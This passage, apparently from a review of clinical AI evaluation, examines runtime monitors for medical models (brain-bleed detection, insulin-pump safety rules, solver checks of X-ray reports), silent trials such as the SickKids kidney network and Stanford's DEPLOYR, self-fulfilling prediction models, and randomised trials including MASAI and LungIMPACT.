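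The stricter rule for negative answers is meant to limit false alarms. Even so, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, conclude that where bleeds are rare, false alarms about negative answers often outweigh the gains. At a prevalence of 5%, the monitor wrongly flagged 1.4% of negative answers and raised their accuracy by 0.41%. But comparing those percentages treats an unnecessary review as equal to a missed brain bleed. Among 10,000 patients, they amount to about 130 unnecessary reviews and 38 extra bleeds found, and many hospitals would accept that ratio of three or four unnecessary reviews per extra bleed.

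The figure of 38 is optimistic because the researchers assumed that radiologists would correct every error the monitor flagged. Radiologists who read every scan anyway would also find some of those bleeds without a warning.

A hospital needs to know its own prevalence of bleeds to set the limits. Stanford Medicine's summary places the net benefit for negative answers at the prevalence typical of emergency departments, which in the study means 30%. But Fang and colleagues found bleeds in 6.5% of emergency scans and 34.8% of inpatient scans at their own hospital. Anyone relying on the summary there would expect the benefit in the emergency department, although the inpatient prevalence is the one close to 30%. The 2026 brief also reports that the monitor's performance differed by sex, age and race, and that each new use requires another labelled dataset.

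### Rules around an insulin pump

Insulin delivery suits simpler monitors, because doctors can state in advance many of the commands that would be dangerous. An artificial pancreas reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and tells a pump how much insulin to give. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, placed a monitor between the controller and the pump. It has twelve rules, of which this is typical:

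if glucose is above target and rising, and insulin on board is falling and below β, do not reduce the insulin.

Insulin on board is the amount from earlier doses that is still active. Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL and β is 1 unit. If glucose is 190 mg/dL and rising, and only 0.6 units remain active, the monitor overrides a command to cut the dose. Other rules prevent the controller from adding insulin when glucose is low and falling. The monitor needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it could apply the same rules to an opaque network. However, the controllers in this study were conventional programs.

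The researchers tested it on 20 simulated patients, ten of them based on data from real adults. They ran 882 simulations per patient, each covering about 12 hours, and in each one injected a temporary fault into the controller, such as a frozen glucose reading or an insulin rate stuck at its maximum. The runs became hazardous 34% of the time on one simulator and 39% on the other.

The monitor missed no more than about 1% of the hazardous runs and raised false alarms in 10 to 12% of the harmless ones. It gave about two hours' warning on average. The researchers then let it correct the commands, and did the same with three other monitors.

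| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, fitted to each patient | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Equations for the patient's glucose | 4.3% | 123 |

The last column matters because a false alarm can injure someone when the monitor acts on it. The first row shows that detecting a hazard is much easier than preventing it. A pump can add insulin or stop adding it, but it cannot take back a dose or raise the patient's glucose. The corrections were also crude, since the monitor either stopped the insulin or gave the maximum.

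In the three patients whose results the researchers give in detail, limits (β) fitted to the individual missed 0 to 2% of hazards, compared with 21 to 28% for limits fitted to other patients. Fitting the limits to a patient takes several days of that patient's data. It also requires simulated faults, because nobody can inject faults into a real patient's pump.

These simulated patients did not eat or exercise, and their sensors always worked. The test faults were also the same kinds as those used to fit the limits. A child who eats an unannounced snack and then plays football would be a much harder test.

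*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) addresses the crude corrections by combining rules with learned forecasts. The system predicts the patient's glucose, plans a route back to the target range and chooses doses that follow it. In 6,545 simulated runs that had been hazardous without a monitor, rules alone prevented 50.9% of the hazards, a learned system without the rules prevented 52.7%, and the combination prevented 92.8% without causing new ones. On their own, the rules gave only the direction of a dose change, while the learned system gave exact doses that sometimes broke the rules.

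The researchers used real patients' records only to test the glucose forecasts, which had typical errors of 6 to 8 mg/dL. The 92.8% figure comes entirely from simulations, which again left out meals and exercise.

### When a safety rule makes control worse

Kwon and colleagues monitored neural-network controllers, each trained by trial and error on a single simulated patient. They used eight training methods designed to respect safety limits. For seven of the eight, the time spent with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL fell by 8 to 13 percentage points when a controller was used on patients it had not been trained on. The eighth had performed badly from the start.

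They then added a monitor with fixed rules, modelled on pumps that suspend insulin when glucose is low. It often made glucose control worse than having no monitor, because rules that were each sensible in isolation together made glucose swing between high and low. A large correction for high glucose overshot and caused low glucose, the monitor then recommended eating, and glucose rose again.

Their alternative forecasts glucose over the next two hours for each action the controller is considering, and makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. Among simulated patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, it increased time in range for all eight methods, by 2 to 14 points. Among those without a pump, the increase was 1 to 12 points, but glucose also swung more widely with three of the methods. It could not make the worst controllers perform well, because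 it only chooses among the actions they propose.

A theorem supports the 80 mg/dL limit. Suppose the forecast overestimates glucose by more than ε with probability at most α. If the monitor allows only actions whose forecast stays above 70 + ε, true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The 80 mg/dL limit corresponds to ε = 10.

The monitor in the experiments differs from this in two ways. It discourages risky actions without forbidding them, so the controller may still take one. It also suspends the forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there made it overreact. That range includes the 70 mg/dL that the theorem is about. The value of α must also hold for the individual patient, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. This guarantee is only as good as a learned model's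 predictions for a new patient, whereas the vancomycin proof in "Mathematical proof of how a network behaves" covers every input in a stated range.

### Checking a radiology report against itself

Another check is whether a written report's conclusions follow from its observations. Vision-language models that draft chest X-ray reports usually write a findings section, which describes the image, and an impression, which names the diagnoses. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic solver to test whether the diagnoses follow from the findings.

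A small language model first converts the findings into a list of yes/no facts, counting anything the report doesn't mention as absent. The solver then combines these facts with medical rules that GPT-5.2 drafted from clinical guidelines and clinicians corrected. For each diagnosis in the impression, the solver checks whether the facts and rules could all be true while the diagnosis is false. If they couldn't, the findings entail the diagnosis.

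For example, suppose the only abnormality mentioned in the findings is a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm). One rule is that a blunted angle means a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Another is that consolidation (a solid-looking patch of lung) means pneumonia.

| Diagnosis in the impression | Could it be false, given the facts and rules? | Verdict |
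|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | No, the first rule forces it | Supported |
| Pneumonia | Yes, nothing forces it | Unsupported |

The solver can also find omissions. If the impression had left out the effusion, the solver could have flagged it as a missing conclusion that the findings required. Each check takes milliseconds.

Singh and colleagues applied this to seven models on five collections of chest X-rays. They define soundness as the share of diagnoses in the impression that are entailed by the findings, and set a target of 0.99 for safety-critical use. Only Qwen3-VL-8B reached it, at 0.994, though it often omitted diagnoses that its findings entailed. The other six scored between 0.956 and 0.981.

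Those scores may overstate the models' performance. The formula for soundness is the usual formula for precision, but the researchers report precision separately for the same comparison, and it ranges from only 0.47 to 0.94. They may have computed soundness in a way that also credits the model for diagnoses it rightly left out. By the precision figures, about half of the weakest model's diagnoses lacked support in its own findings.

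The researchers then used the solver as a filter that deletes every unsupported diagnosis, and tested it on two collections of images with diagnostic labels. They say the filter "provably eliminates unsupported hallucinations", but soundness after filtering was between 0.93 and 0.98, below their target for every model. If soundness still meant agreement with the findings, it would be exactly 1, because the filter keeps only diagnoses that the findings entail. These scores most likely compare the remaining diagnoses with the labels. In that case, the claim can be true in the narrow sense that every remaining diagnosis follows from the report's findings, even though some are wrong about the patient.

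Filtering also deleted correct diagnoses. Precision here is the share of the model's diagnoses that match the labels, and recall is the share of labelled diagnoses that the model outputs.

| Model and collection | Soundness before | Soundness after | Change in precision | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, NIH | 0.95 | 0.98 | +17.8 points | −3.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, CheXpert | 0.96 | 0.97 | +1.3 points | −1.1 points |
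| Lingshu-7B, CheXpert | 0.92 | 0.95 | +0.3 points | −9.2 points |

The trade-off is good in the first row but bad in the last. Singh and colleagues consider the loss of recall modest and clinically worthwhile because the filter avoids false positives. But for Lingshu-7B, the filter lost about nine of every 100 labelled diagnoses and barely improved precision. Flagging an unsupported diagnosis for the radiologist would be safer than silently deleting it.

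X-ray findings seldom prove a diagnosis. A blunted angle usually means fluid, but an old scar can look the same. A rule that treats the link as certain will accept some wrong diagnoses, and a stricter rule will reject some correct ones. The translation into facts can also be wrong. Specialists found no errors in the 100 translations they checked, but by the rule of three, the error rate could still be up to about 3%.

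The solver never uses the image, which is the greatest limitation. If a model reports a blunted angle that is not in the image and concludes that there is an effusion, the report passes. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described images that nobody had supplied, and such a report could be fully consistent. Singh and colleagues leave the radiologist to confirm the findings, so the check saves no work at the step where these models are least reliable.

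### The cost of alarms and deferrals

Someone must set the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, and a stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. When the main model is usually right, most alarms will be false, for the same reason that most positive tests for a rare disease can be false. If the model is wrong for 2% of patients, and its monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct outputs, about three in four alarms are false, and staff who learn this may stop checking them.

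Adding monitors increases the share of outputs that are wrongly flagged. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend one monitor for each serious threat at each vulnerable point in a system. If ten monitors each wrongly flag 2% of outputs, independently of one another, then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of outputs will have at least one false flag.

Deferral sends cases to staff, often the hardest ones. Liu's probe raised a language model's accuracy on exam questions by 5.5 points, but only by leaving 40% of them unanswered. A clinic that deferred that many cases would still need nearly half the staff time it needed before, and a night shift with one radiologist may have no time to spare. A hospital therefore has to know how accurate the outputs that pass are, how many cases the monitor defers, how long those cases wait and how often staff get them right.

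A monitor can also do harm when it raises no alert. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement among networks on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. A radiologist who would have looked twice at a faint bleed may not do so after six networks have classified the scan as clear.

### When the monitor is also a learned model

Several of these monitors are themselves opaque networks, so the questions about the original model apply to them too. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues reply that a monitor is easier to test than the model it checks, because it gives a yes/no answer to a narrower question. This is true of a monitor that detects blurred images, but much less true of one that decides whether a model has missed a bleed. That task is almost as hard as finding the bleed, and the Stanford monitor needed five bleed detectors to do it.

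Learned monitors can also fail when conditions change. In the 2021 insulin study, Zhou and colleagues ran the learned monitors on simulations without injected faults. The monitors' F1 scores, which reflect both missed hazards and false alarms, fell by at least 48.9% relative to the simulations with faults, compared with 3.9% for the twelve rules.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares a solver with language models that judge whether sets of clinical rules are safe. A rule set is unsafe if, for example, it can drop a patient's unmet need from the record before anyone has dealt with it. Of 832 artificial rule sets, 612 broke a safety requirement. The solver and a leading commercial model each found all 612 without a false alarm, the solver in about 3 milliseconds per set and the model in about 6 seconds. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave 17 wrong verdicts, including six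 verdicts of "safe" for unsafe sets. All 17 were on deliberately difficult puzzles, and none were on the more realistic cases.

The leading model caught all 612 violations, which is good evidence, but by the rule of three its miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 0.5%, and the next version of the model may not do as well. The solver, by contrast, proves its verdict for each rule set over every input, but only for rules that someone has written in a form it can process. No such form exists for most of what a radiologist does, so a monitor for image readings will usually have to be learned from data.

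A hospital that uses a monitor model should test it mainly on the cases its main model gets wrong. A monitor can be highly accurate overall and still be useless if its few mistakes are on those same cases. The hospital has to repeat the test whenever either model changes, since a new version of the main model may make errors that the monitor shares.

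## Silent trials

Before a hospital lets a model or its monitor affect care, it can run a silent trial, testing them on live patients without showing the outputs to the staff who treat those patients. The model receives each patient's data when staff would use its prediction, and the system stores the prediction while clinicians treat the patient as usual. Researchers later score the stored predictions against what happened, for instance whether the patient needed surgery. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses for silent trials, including choosing alarm thresholds, testing how a tool fits into staff routines and checking whether it is fair to local patients.

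Hiding the outputs protects patients from bad predictions and makes the results easier to interpret. If surgeons saw a prediction that a child would need an operation, they might operate because of it, and the prediction would then count as correct. A warning that helped staff prevent a cardiac arrest would count as false. Hidden outputs cannot cause either error, though a nurse who spots the danger herself may still prevent the event the model predicted.

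### Data missing at the moment of prediction

Developers usually train models on a research database, which the hospital copies from its live records through several rounds of conversion. The copy can be more complete than the live record was when a prediction was needed. For example, staff may enter a diagnosis on Thursday, but the database may date it to Monday. A model tested on the database can then use that diagnosis for a Monday prediction, even though it would not yet have been in the live record.

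Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, measured the difference at Stanford. They built 12 models that predict whether a laboratory result will be abnormal, aiming to discourage tests with predictable results. They trained the models on orders placed between 2015 and 2021. For five weeks in early 2023, the models ran silently whenever a clinician signed an order for one of the tests. The table shows five of the 12 models.

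| Result predicted | AUROC, stored data | AUROC, live data |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Hemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 |

All 12 models did worse on live data, by 1 to 8 points (4.7 on average). Chance could explain some of the smaller drops, but probably not a drop in every model. Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes: changes in patients or practice since 2021, fields that were unavailable at prediction time, and errors in matching live fields to those in the research database. They do not say how much each contributed, but the models did better when more fields were available.

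A silent trial can also reveal that developers tested a model on the wrong patients. They may have excluded people from the stored data for reasons that became known only later, such as a diagnosis that stayed uncertain. The live model has to make predictions for those people too, because nobody can identify them yet.

### A kidney model that flagged every scan

A neural network failed badly in a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes the network, which reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. The network was meant to identify these children early and spare the others invasive tests.

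On held-out scans, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. It then ran silently from August to December 2020 on 523 kidney scans from 150 children. During that period, it flagged every scan and ranked them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%.

The team suspected three changes. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, 42% compared with 36%. The training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. JPEG compression discards some detail and slightly alters the rest, whereas PNG compression does neither.

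| Version tested on the first silent trial's scans | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original network | 0.50 |
| Age and side of kidney added as inputs | 0.51 |
| Images saved as JPEGs, age and side added | 0.85 |
| Images saved as JPEGs, no other inputs | 0.84 |

In Kwong and colleagues' results, almost all of the recovery seems to come from changing the file format, although they attribute it to correcting all three problems. Accounting for age and side barely helped, while saving the images as JPEGs restored most of the performance even without those two corrections. The network's software displayed Grad-CAM heat maps, but the researchers identified the cause by changing the images and measuring performance again.

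The 0.85 is not a clean test result, because the team had used the same scans to find the repair. They therefore retrained the network on the old and new data together and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans. The retrained network's AUROC was 0.91, or 0.92 without age and side.

The alarm threshold remained a problem. The researchers had set it to give a sensitivity of about 90%, but in the second trial the sensitivity was 97% and the specificity only 54%. By these figures, the network flagged about 366 scans, of which 73, or one in five, showed a kidney that needed surgery. A clinic could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the network would then miss more obstructions, and the clinic would need to test the new threshold on further patients.

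### Hospital stays and chest X-rays

More recent silent trials have produced less dramatic results that are harder to interpret. Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model uses a child's first day of records to predict whether a stay for heart treatment will last one to three days or longer. It was 88% accurate on stored cases and 77.6% in a six-month silent trial of 1,052 admissions.

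The researchers call these results consistent, although the error rate nearly doubled. A change in the mix of patients accounts for only about two of the ten percentage points of accuracy lost. By the researchers' figures, about 61% of the live stays were long, compared with 73% of the stored ones. But the model also got worse within each group, falling from 79% to 70% correct for short stays and from 91% to 82% for long ones.

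Data recorded late may be part of the explanation. The researchers assumed that a child's initial diagnosis codes existed before admission, but the codes in their data include physical therapy and dietary counselling, which staff may well record later in a stay. If so, the model was trained on information that was not yet available when it ran live.

Rigny and colleagues also report that their models outperform clinicians, but they base this on six clinicians' judgements of 50 stored cases. A silent trial would allow a better comparison, because doctors could record their own predictions for the same live patients without seeing the model's.

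Hospitals in Greater Manchester used a silent trial to decide how to set up commercial software that looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays. Each hospital chooses which findings should move an X-ray up the queue for a radiologist. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes running the software silently on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors and separately on X-rays from 1,282 past patients with lung cancer.

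| Findings that trigger priority | Live X-rays given priority | Past cancers given priority |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| 32 | 21.6% | 95.9% |
| 41 | 37.9% | 97.3% |

The hospitals chose the list of 32. The longer list would have caught only 18 more of the 1,282 past cancers but produced three-quarters more priority X-rays. A department short of radiologists needs to know this before it switches the software on.

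The trial is much weaker evidence about how well the software detects cancer. The researchers, who included staff of the software's maker, did not establish which of the 13,802 patients had cancer and assumed that 1% did. All the past cancers came from patients whose original X-ray report had already described an abnormality, so they can't show whether the software finds cancers that radiologists miss. The researchers also estimate that 99.95% of X-rays without priority are free of detectable cancer, but at a prevalence of 1%, the figure would be 99% even if the software gave no X-ray priority.

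### Uneven practice and the CANAIRI project

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, February 2026) covers work published from 2015 to 2025 and includes 75 of the 891 articles found. Nearly all reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against the patients' true condition, as established at the hospital, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The articles also included less about how staff would use the tool and whether anyone had consulted them.

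Even these 75 articles may give too favourable a picture, because hospitals have little reason to publish a report on a model they have dropped. Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist who worked at SickKids, calls the silent trial the "algorithm graveyard" in the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*.

Silent trials still had no formal guidelines when the review appeared, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden leads an international group, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), that is trying to write them. Its members include Oakden-Rayner, who studied hidden groups of patients, and London, who argues that medicine should judge opaque models by careful testing.

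CANAIRI proposes expanding silent trials into "translational trials", which would examine accuracy as well as how people work with the tool, whether it fits the hospital's systems, what it costs and whether the community accepts it. The group is developing its guidance through a Delphi study, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. Health AI Partnership's *The CANAIRI in the coal mine* describes emerging findings from that study and a toolkit that is still being developed. McCradden hopes that silent trials will eventually become mandatory.

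A broad requirement could be hard for small hospitals to meet. The computing can be cheap, as Corbin and colleagues spent less than $300 on cloud services for all 12 models. But they also needed engineers, data scientists and specialists in the hospital's record system, and confirming patients' diagnoses takes clinicians' time.

### What remains untested

Because staff do not see the outputs, a silent trial cannot show whether they would follow good advice, reject bad advice or ignore both. It also cannot show whether patients would benefit. Answering these questions requires the trials described in "Trials in which the model affects care".

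Rare harms are also likely to go unseen. If a particular failure never occurred in 1,052 admissions, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. The uncertainty is much greater for small groups. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls and cite their subgroup results as support for the network's safety. But the second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. Although the network detected all six, its true miss rate for girls could be as high as 39%.

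A shortcut can go undetected in a silent trial too, because live data from the same hospital usually contain the same misleading link as the stored data. A trial of a few weeks or months also provides little evidence about slower changes, which hospitals have to watch for after deployment.

### Whether to act on a hidden warning

Suppose a model whose output is hidden from clinicians predicts that a child is about to have a cardiac arrest, and the child's nurse has noticed nothing. A researcher who saw the prediction in time could warn the nurse. The main argument against doing so is that nobody yet knows whether the model's warnings are reliable. The first version of the kidney network flagged all 387 scans of unobstructed kidneys, and passing on those warnings could have led to needless tests on infants.

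A large number of false alarms can also make it impractical to require researchers to pass on every warning. *Machine MD* (Nunnelley, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting cardiac arrest in the intensive care unit at SickKids, which has about 100 arrests a year. Its developers estimated that checking 30 beds every five minutes would produce about 30,000 false alarms a year, or 82 a day. A researcher who reported each one would in effect be putting the alarm system into use before anyone had tested it.

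This argument gets weaker as evidence in the model's favour builds up. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss a related case, in which a hospital already uses a model but withholds its scores for some patients so that developers can retrain it on data the scores haven't influenced. They argue that once a score is accurate enough, doctors must consider it, and that if withholding it could harm patients, doing so may be wrong even with their consent. This suggests setting an end date for a silent trial and deciding in advance what results would justify stopping early.

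It also matters whether a person can check the warning. No one can confirm a 30% risk of cardiac arrest by looking, but if software marks a mass on an X-ray that a radiologist reported as normal, a second radiologist can check the image. If she sees the mass, the hospital should tell the patient, whether or not the software is generally reliable. The Manchester researchers anonymised their data before analysis, which protects privacy but can make it harder to trace such a patient. A hospital could instead keep a secure link to patients' identities and have a clinician outside the treating team promptly review the most serious disagreements. This would alter care for a few patients, so the researchers would need to report those cases separately.

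### Consent

Hospitals have approved silent trials in different ways. At Great Ormond Street, an ethics committee approved the study and did not require individual consent because the data were anonymised and routinely collected. The Manchester hospitals treated theirs as a service evaluation that needed no formal ethics approval. Stanford's ethics board approved the use of stored data for training, while the hospital classed the use of live data as quality improvement.

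Canadian research rules, as Nunnelley and colleagues describe them, let researchers proceed without explicit consent if the study will not adversely affect care, poses no more than minimal risk, and would suffer if they had to ask for it. A silent trial can often meet the first two conditions if the hospital keeps the data secure and nobody acts on the outputs. It may meet the third because the trial needs to include the patients the model would be used on and, as Chislett and colleagues point out, people who volunteer tend to differ from those who do not. The case for an exemption ends once staff see the outputs. Audrey Ferron Parayre, one of the legal experts in the Canadian report, concludes that researchers should get consent before testing the cardiac arrest model in a way that influences care.

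Even if the law does not require consent, patients may want to know about a trial. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families at the kidney clinic, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with a doctor, and some felt they knew too little about it. A hospital could address some of these concerns by telling families about the trial and letting them opt out, though it would then have to check whether those who opted out differed from those who stayed.

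## Trials in which the model affects care

Once staff can see a model's predictions, the predictions change patients' care. Whether patients do better depends on how clinicians respond and whether that response works, and accuracy measures neither. Using a model can even harm patients in ways that make its predictions more accurate.

### How an accurate model can do harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will be alive in six months, and it treats only those with a good chance. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so patients who have them no longer receive radiotherapy. But these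 tumours also respond better to it. The hospital has therefore stopped treating the patients who benefited, and more of them die, so the model's predictions of death come true.

Suppose ten patients have tumours, five fast-growing and five slow-growing, and radiotherapy prolongs life only for the patients with fast-growing ones.

| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Deaths | AUROC |
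|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.80 |

Under the second policy there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. The model ranks 16 pairs correctly, ties eight and ranks one incorrectly. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. Anyone monitoring the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, even though two more patients have died.

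Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting with two groups of patients, whose mix stays the same. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If treatment makes the outcome more likely in both groups, or leaves it unchanged, the model's AUROC cannot fall.

When the outcome is survival, giving a helpful treatment only to patients with a better outlook either raises their survival or, if everyone received it before, lowers the survival of the rest. Both changes widen the gap between the groups, which makes them easier to rank and raises the AUROC, even though the first change is a benefit and the second is a harm. This happens regardless of how accurate the model was on past records, so good external validation does not protect against it.

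Conversely, if doctors treat people at high risk of a heart attack and prevent some of the attacks, the AUROC falls because the model has helped. In this simple setting, only someone who knows the earlier policy can interpret the direction of the change.

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
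| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good chance of a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with a good chance of a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Calibration is more informative. In the example, a calibrated model would have predicted 60% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes did not affect the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions is slightly too strong. If doctors stop giving radiotherapy to patients whose survival does not depend on it, the model stays calibrated and those patients avoid the side effects, which was the hospital's original aim.

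Real policies are rarely this simple, since doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and models use many features. But the researchers' simulations show that the problem can arise with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1. They cite the Manchester score, which is meant to spare small cell lung cancer patients with a poor outlook from overtreatment, as a real example of the same kind of policy, but they do not show that it has harmed anyone.

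### What a trial compares

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is to give it to randomly chosen clinicians and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital installs a model is less reliable, because staff, treatments and patients may also change over that period.

Researchers can randomise individual patients, but a clinician who learns something from the model while treating one patient may apply it to another in the control group. Randomising clinicians avoids this, although colleagues in the same clinic may still share what they learn. Randomising whole clinics or hospitals separates the groups better. Both of these designs need more patients than randomising individuals, because patients who share a clinician or clinic tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information.

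All of these designs test the model together with the people who use it. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) calls this combination an "intervention ensemble" and compares it to a drug, which helps only at the right dose and in the right patients. The ensemble includes the model's alarm threshold, the patients it covers and what staff do with its output. The paper cites research on Sepsis Watch, a hospital warning system whose success depended heavily on nurses who urged other staff to respond. A trial of that system would have partly measured the effect of the nurses' work.

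### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest success so far is MASAI, a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with a program called Transpara. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

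An early safety analysis checked whether the new arrangement was missing cancers. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the analysis covered the first 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These are cancers that screening missed or that grew too quickly for it to catch.

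| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI screening was not worse by more than a set margin of 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its goal because the top of that interval is just below 1.20, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but chance could easily explain the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without it.

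According to the same announcement, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%. The reduced workload is a clear benefit because breast radiologists are scarce, but the increase in cancers found is harder to judge. The sensitivities and interval cancer counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers were found afterwards. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to needless treatment but still raised the measured sensitivity. Telling these apart would take much longer follow-up and a comparison of deaths from breast cancer.

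The marks on suspicious areas were the closest thing to an explanation. They were bundled with the risk score, so the trial cannot show whether radiologists would have done as well with the score alone.

### Two British trials that found no benefit

LungIMPACT tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. It ran at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts from July 2023 to December 2024 and used version 4.0 of the program qXR, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. They switched prioritisation on or off at random each day.

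| | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to a radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Median time to a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Median time to a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The reporting times come from University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The software saved 13 hours, but this was only about 1% of the time to diagnosis. Most of the delay came later. Even among patients who had a CT scan within two weeks, the median wait was eight days in both groups, while the NHS standard for a suspicious X-ray is 72 hours.

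With only 558 lung cancers, the trial cannot rule out a reduction of up to 17% in the time to diagnosis. The result for CT scans is more precise and excludes a reduction of more than 7%. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder the queue in this setting. The silent trial in Greater Manchester could show how many X-rays the AI would move up the queue, but not whether patients would be diagnosed sooner.

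The two groups in LungIMPACT differed only in the order of the queue. The AI software was available in both, so the trial did not test whether AI helps radiologists notice cancers, or whether explanations have any effect. The software's findings differed from the radiologists' reports on 30% of the X-rays, and experts who reviewed these disagreements found something that needed action in about a quarter of them. Using the software as a second check may therefore be more valuable than using it to sort the queue, but that would need its own trial.

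A second trial found no benefit because clinicians seldom used the device. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 family practices with more than 1.5 million patients. About half the practices received stethoscopes that record the heart's sound and electrical activity and give an unexplained yes/no answer for each of three heart conditions. After a year, practices with the stethoscopes had diagnosed heart failure no more often than the others (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Those with the stethoscopes had used them for 12,725 examinations, or about one for every 55 registered patients.

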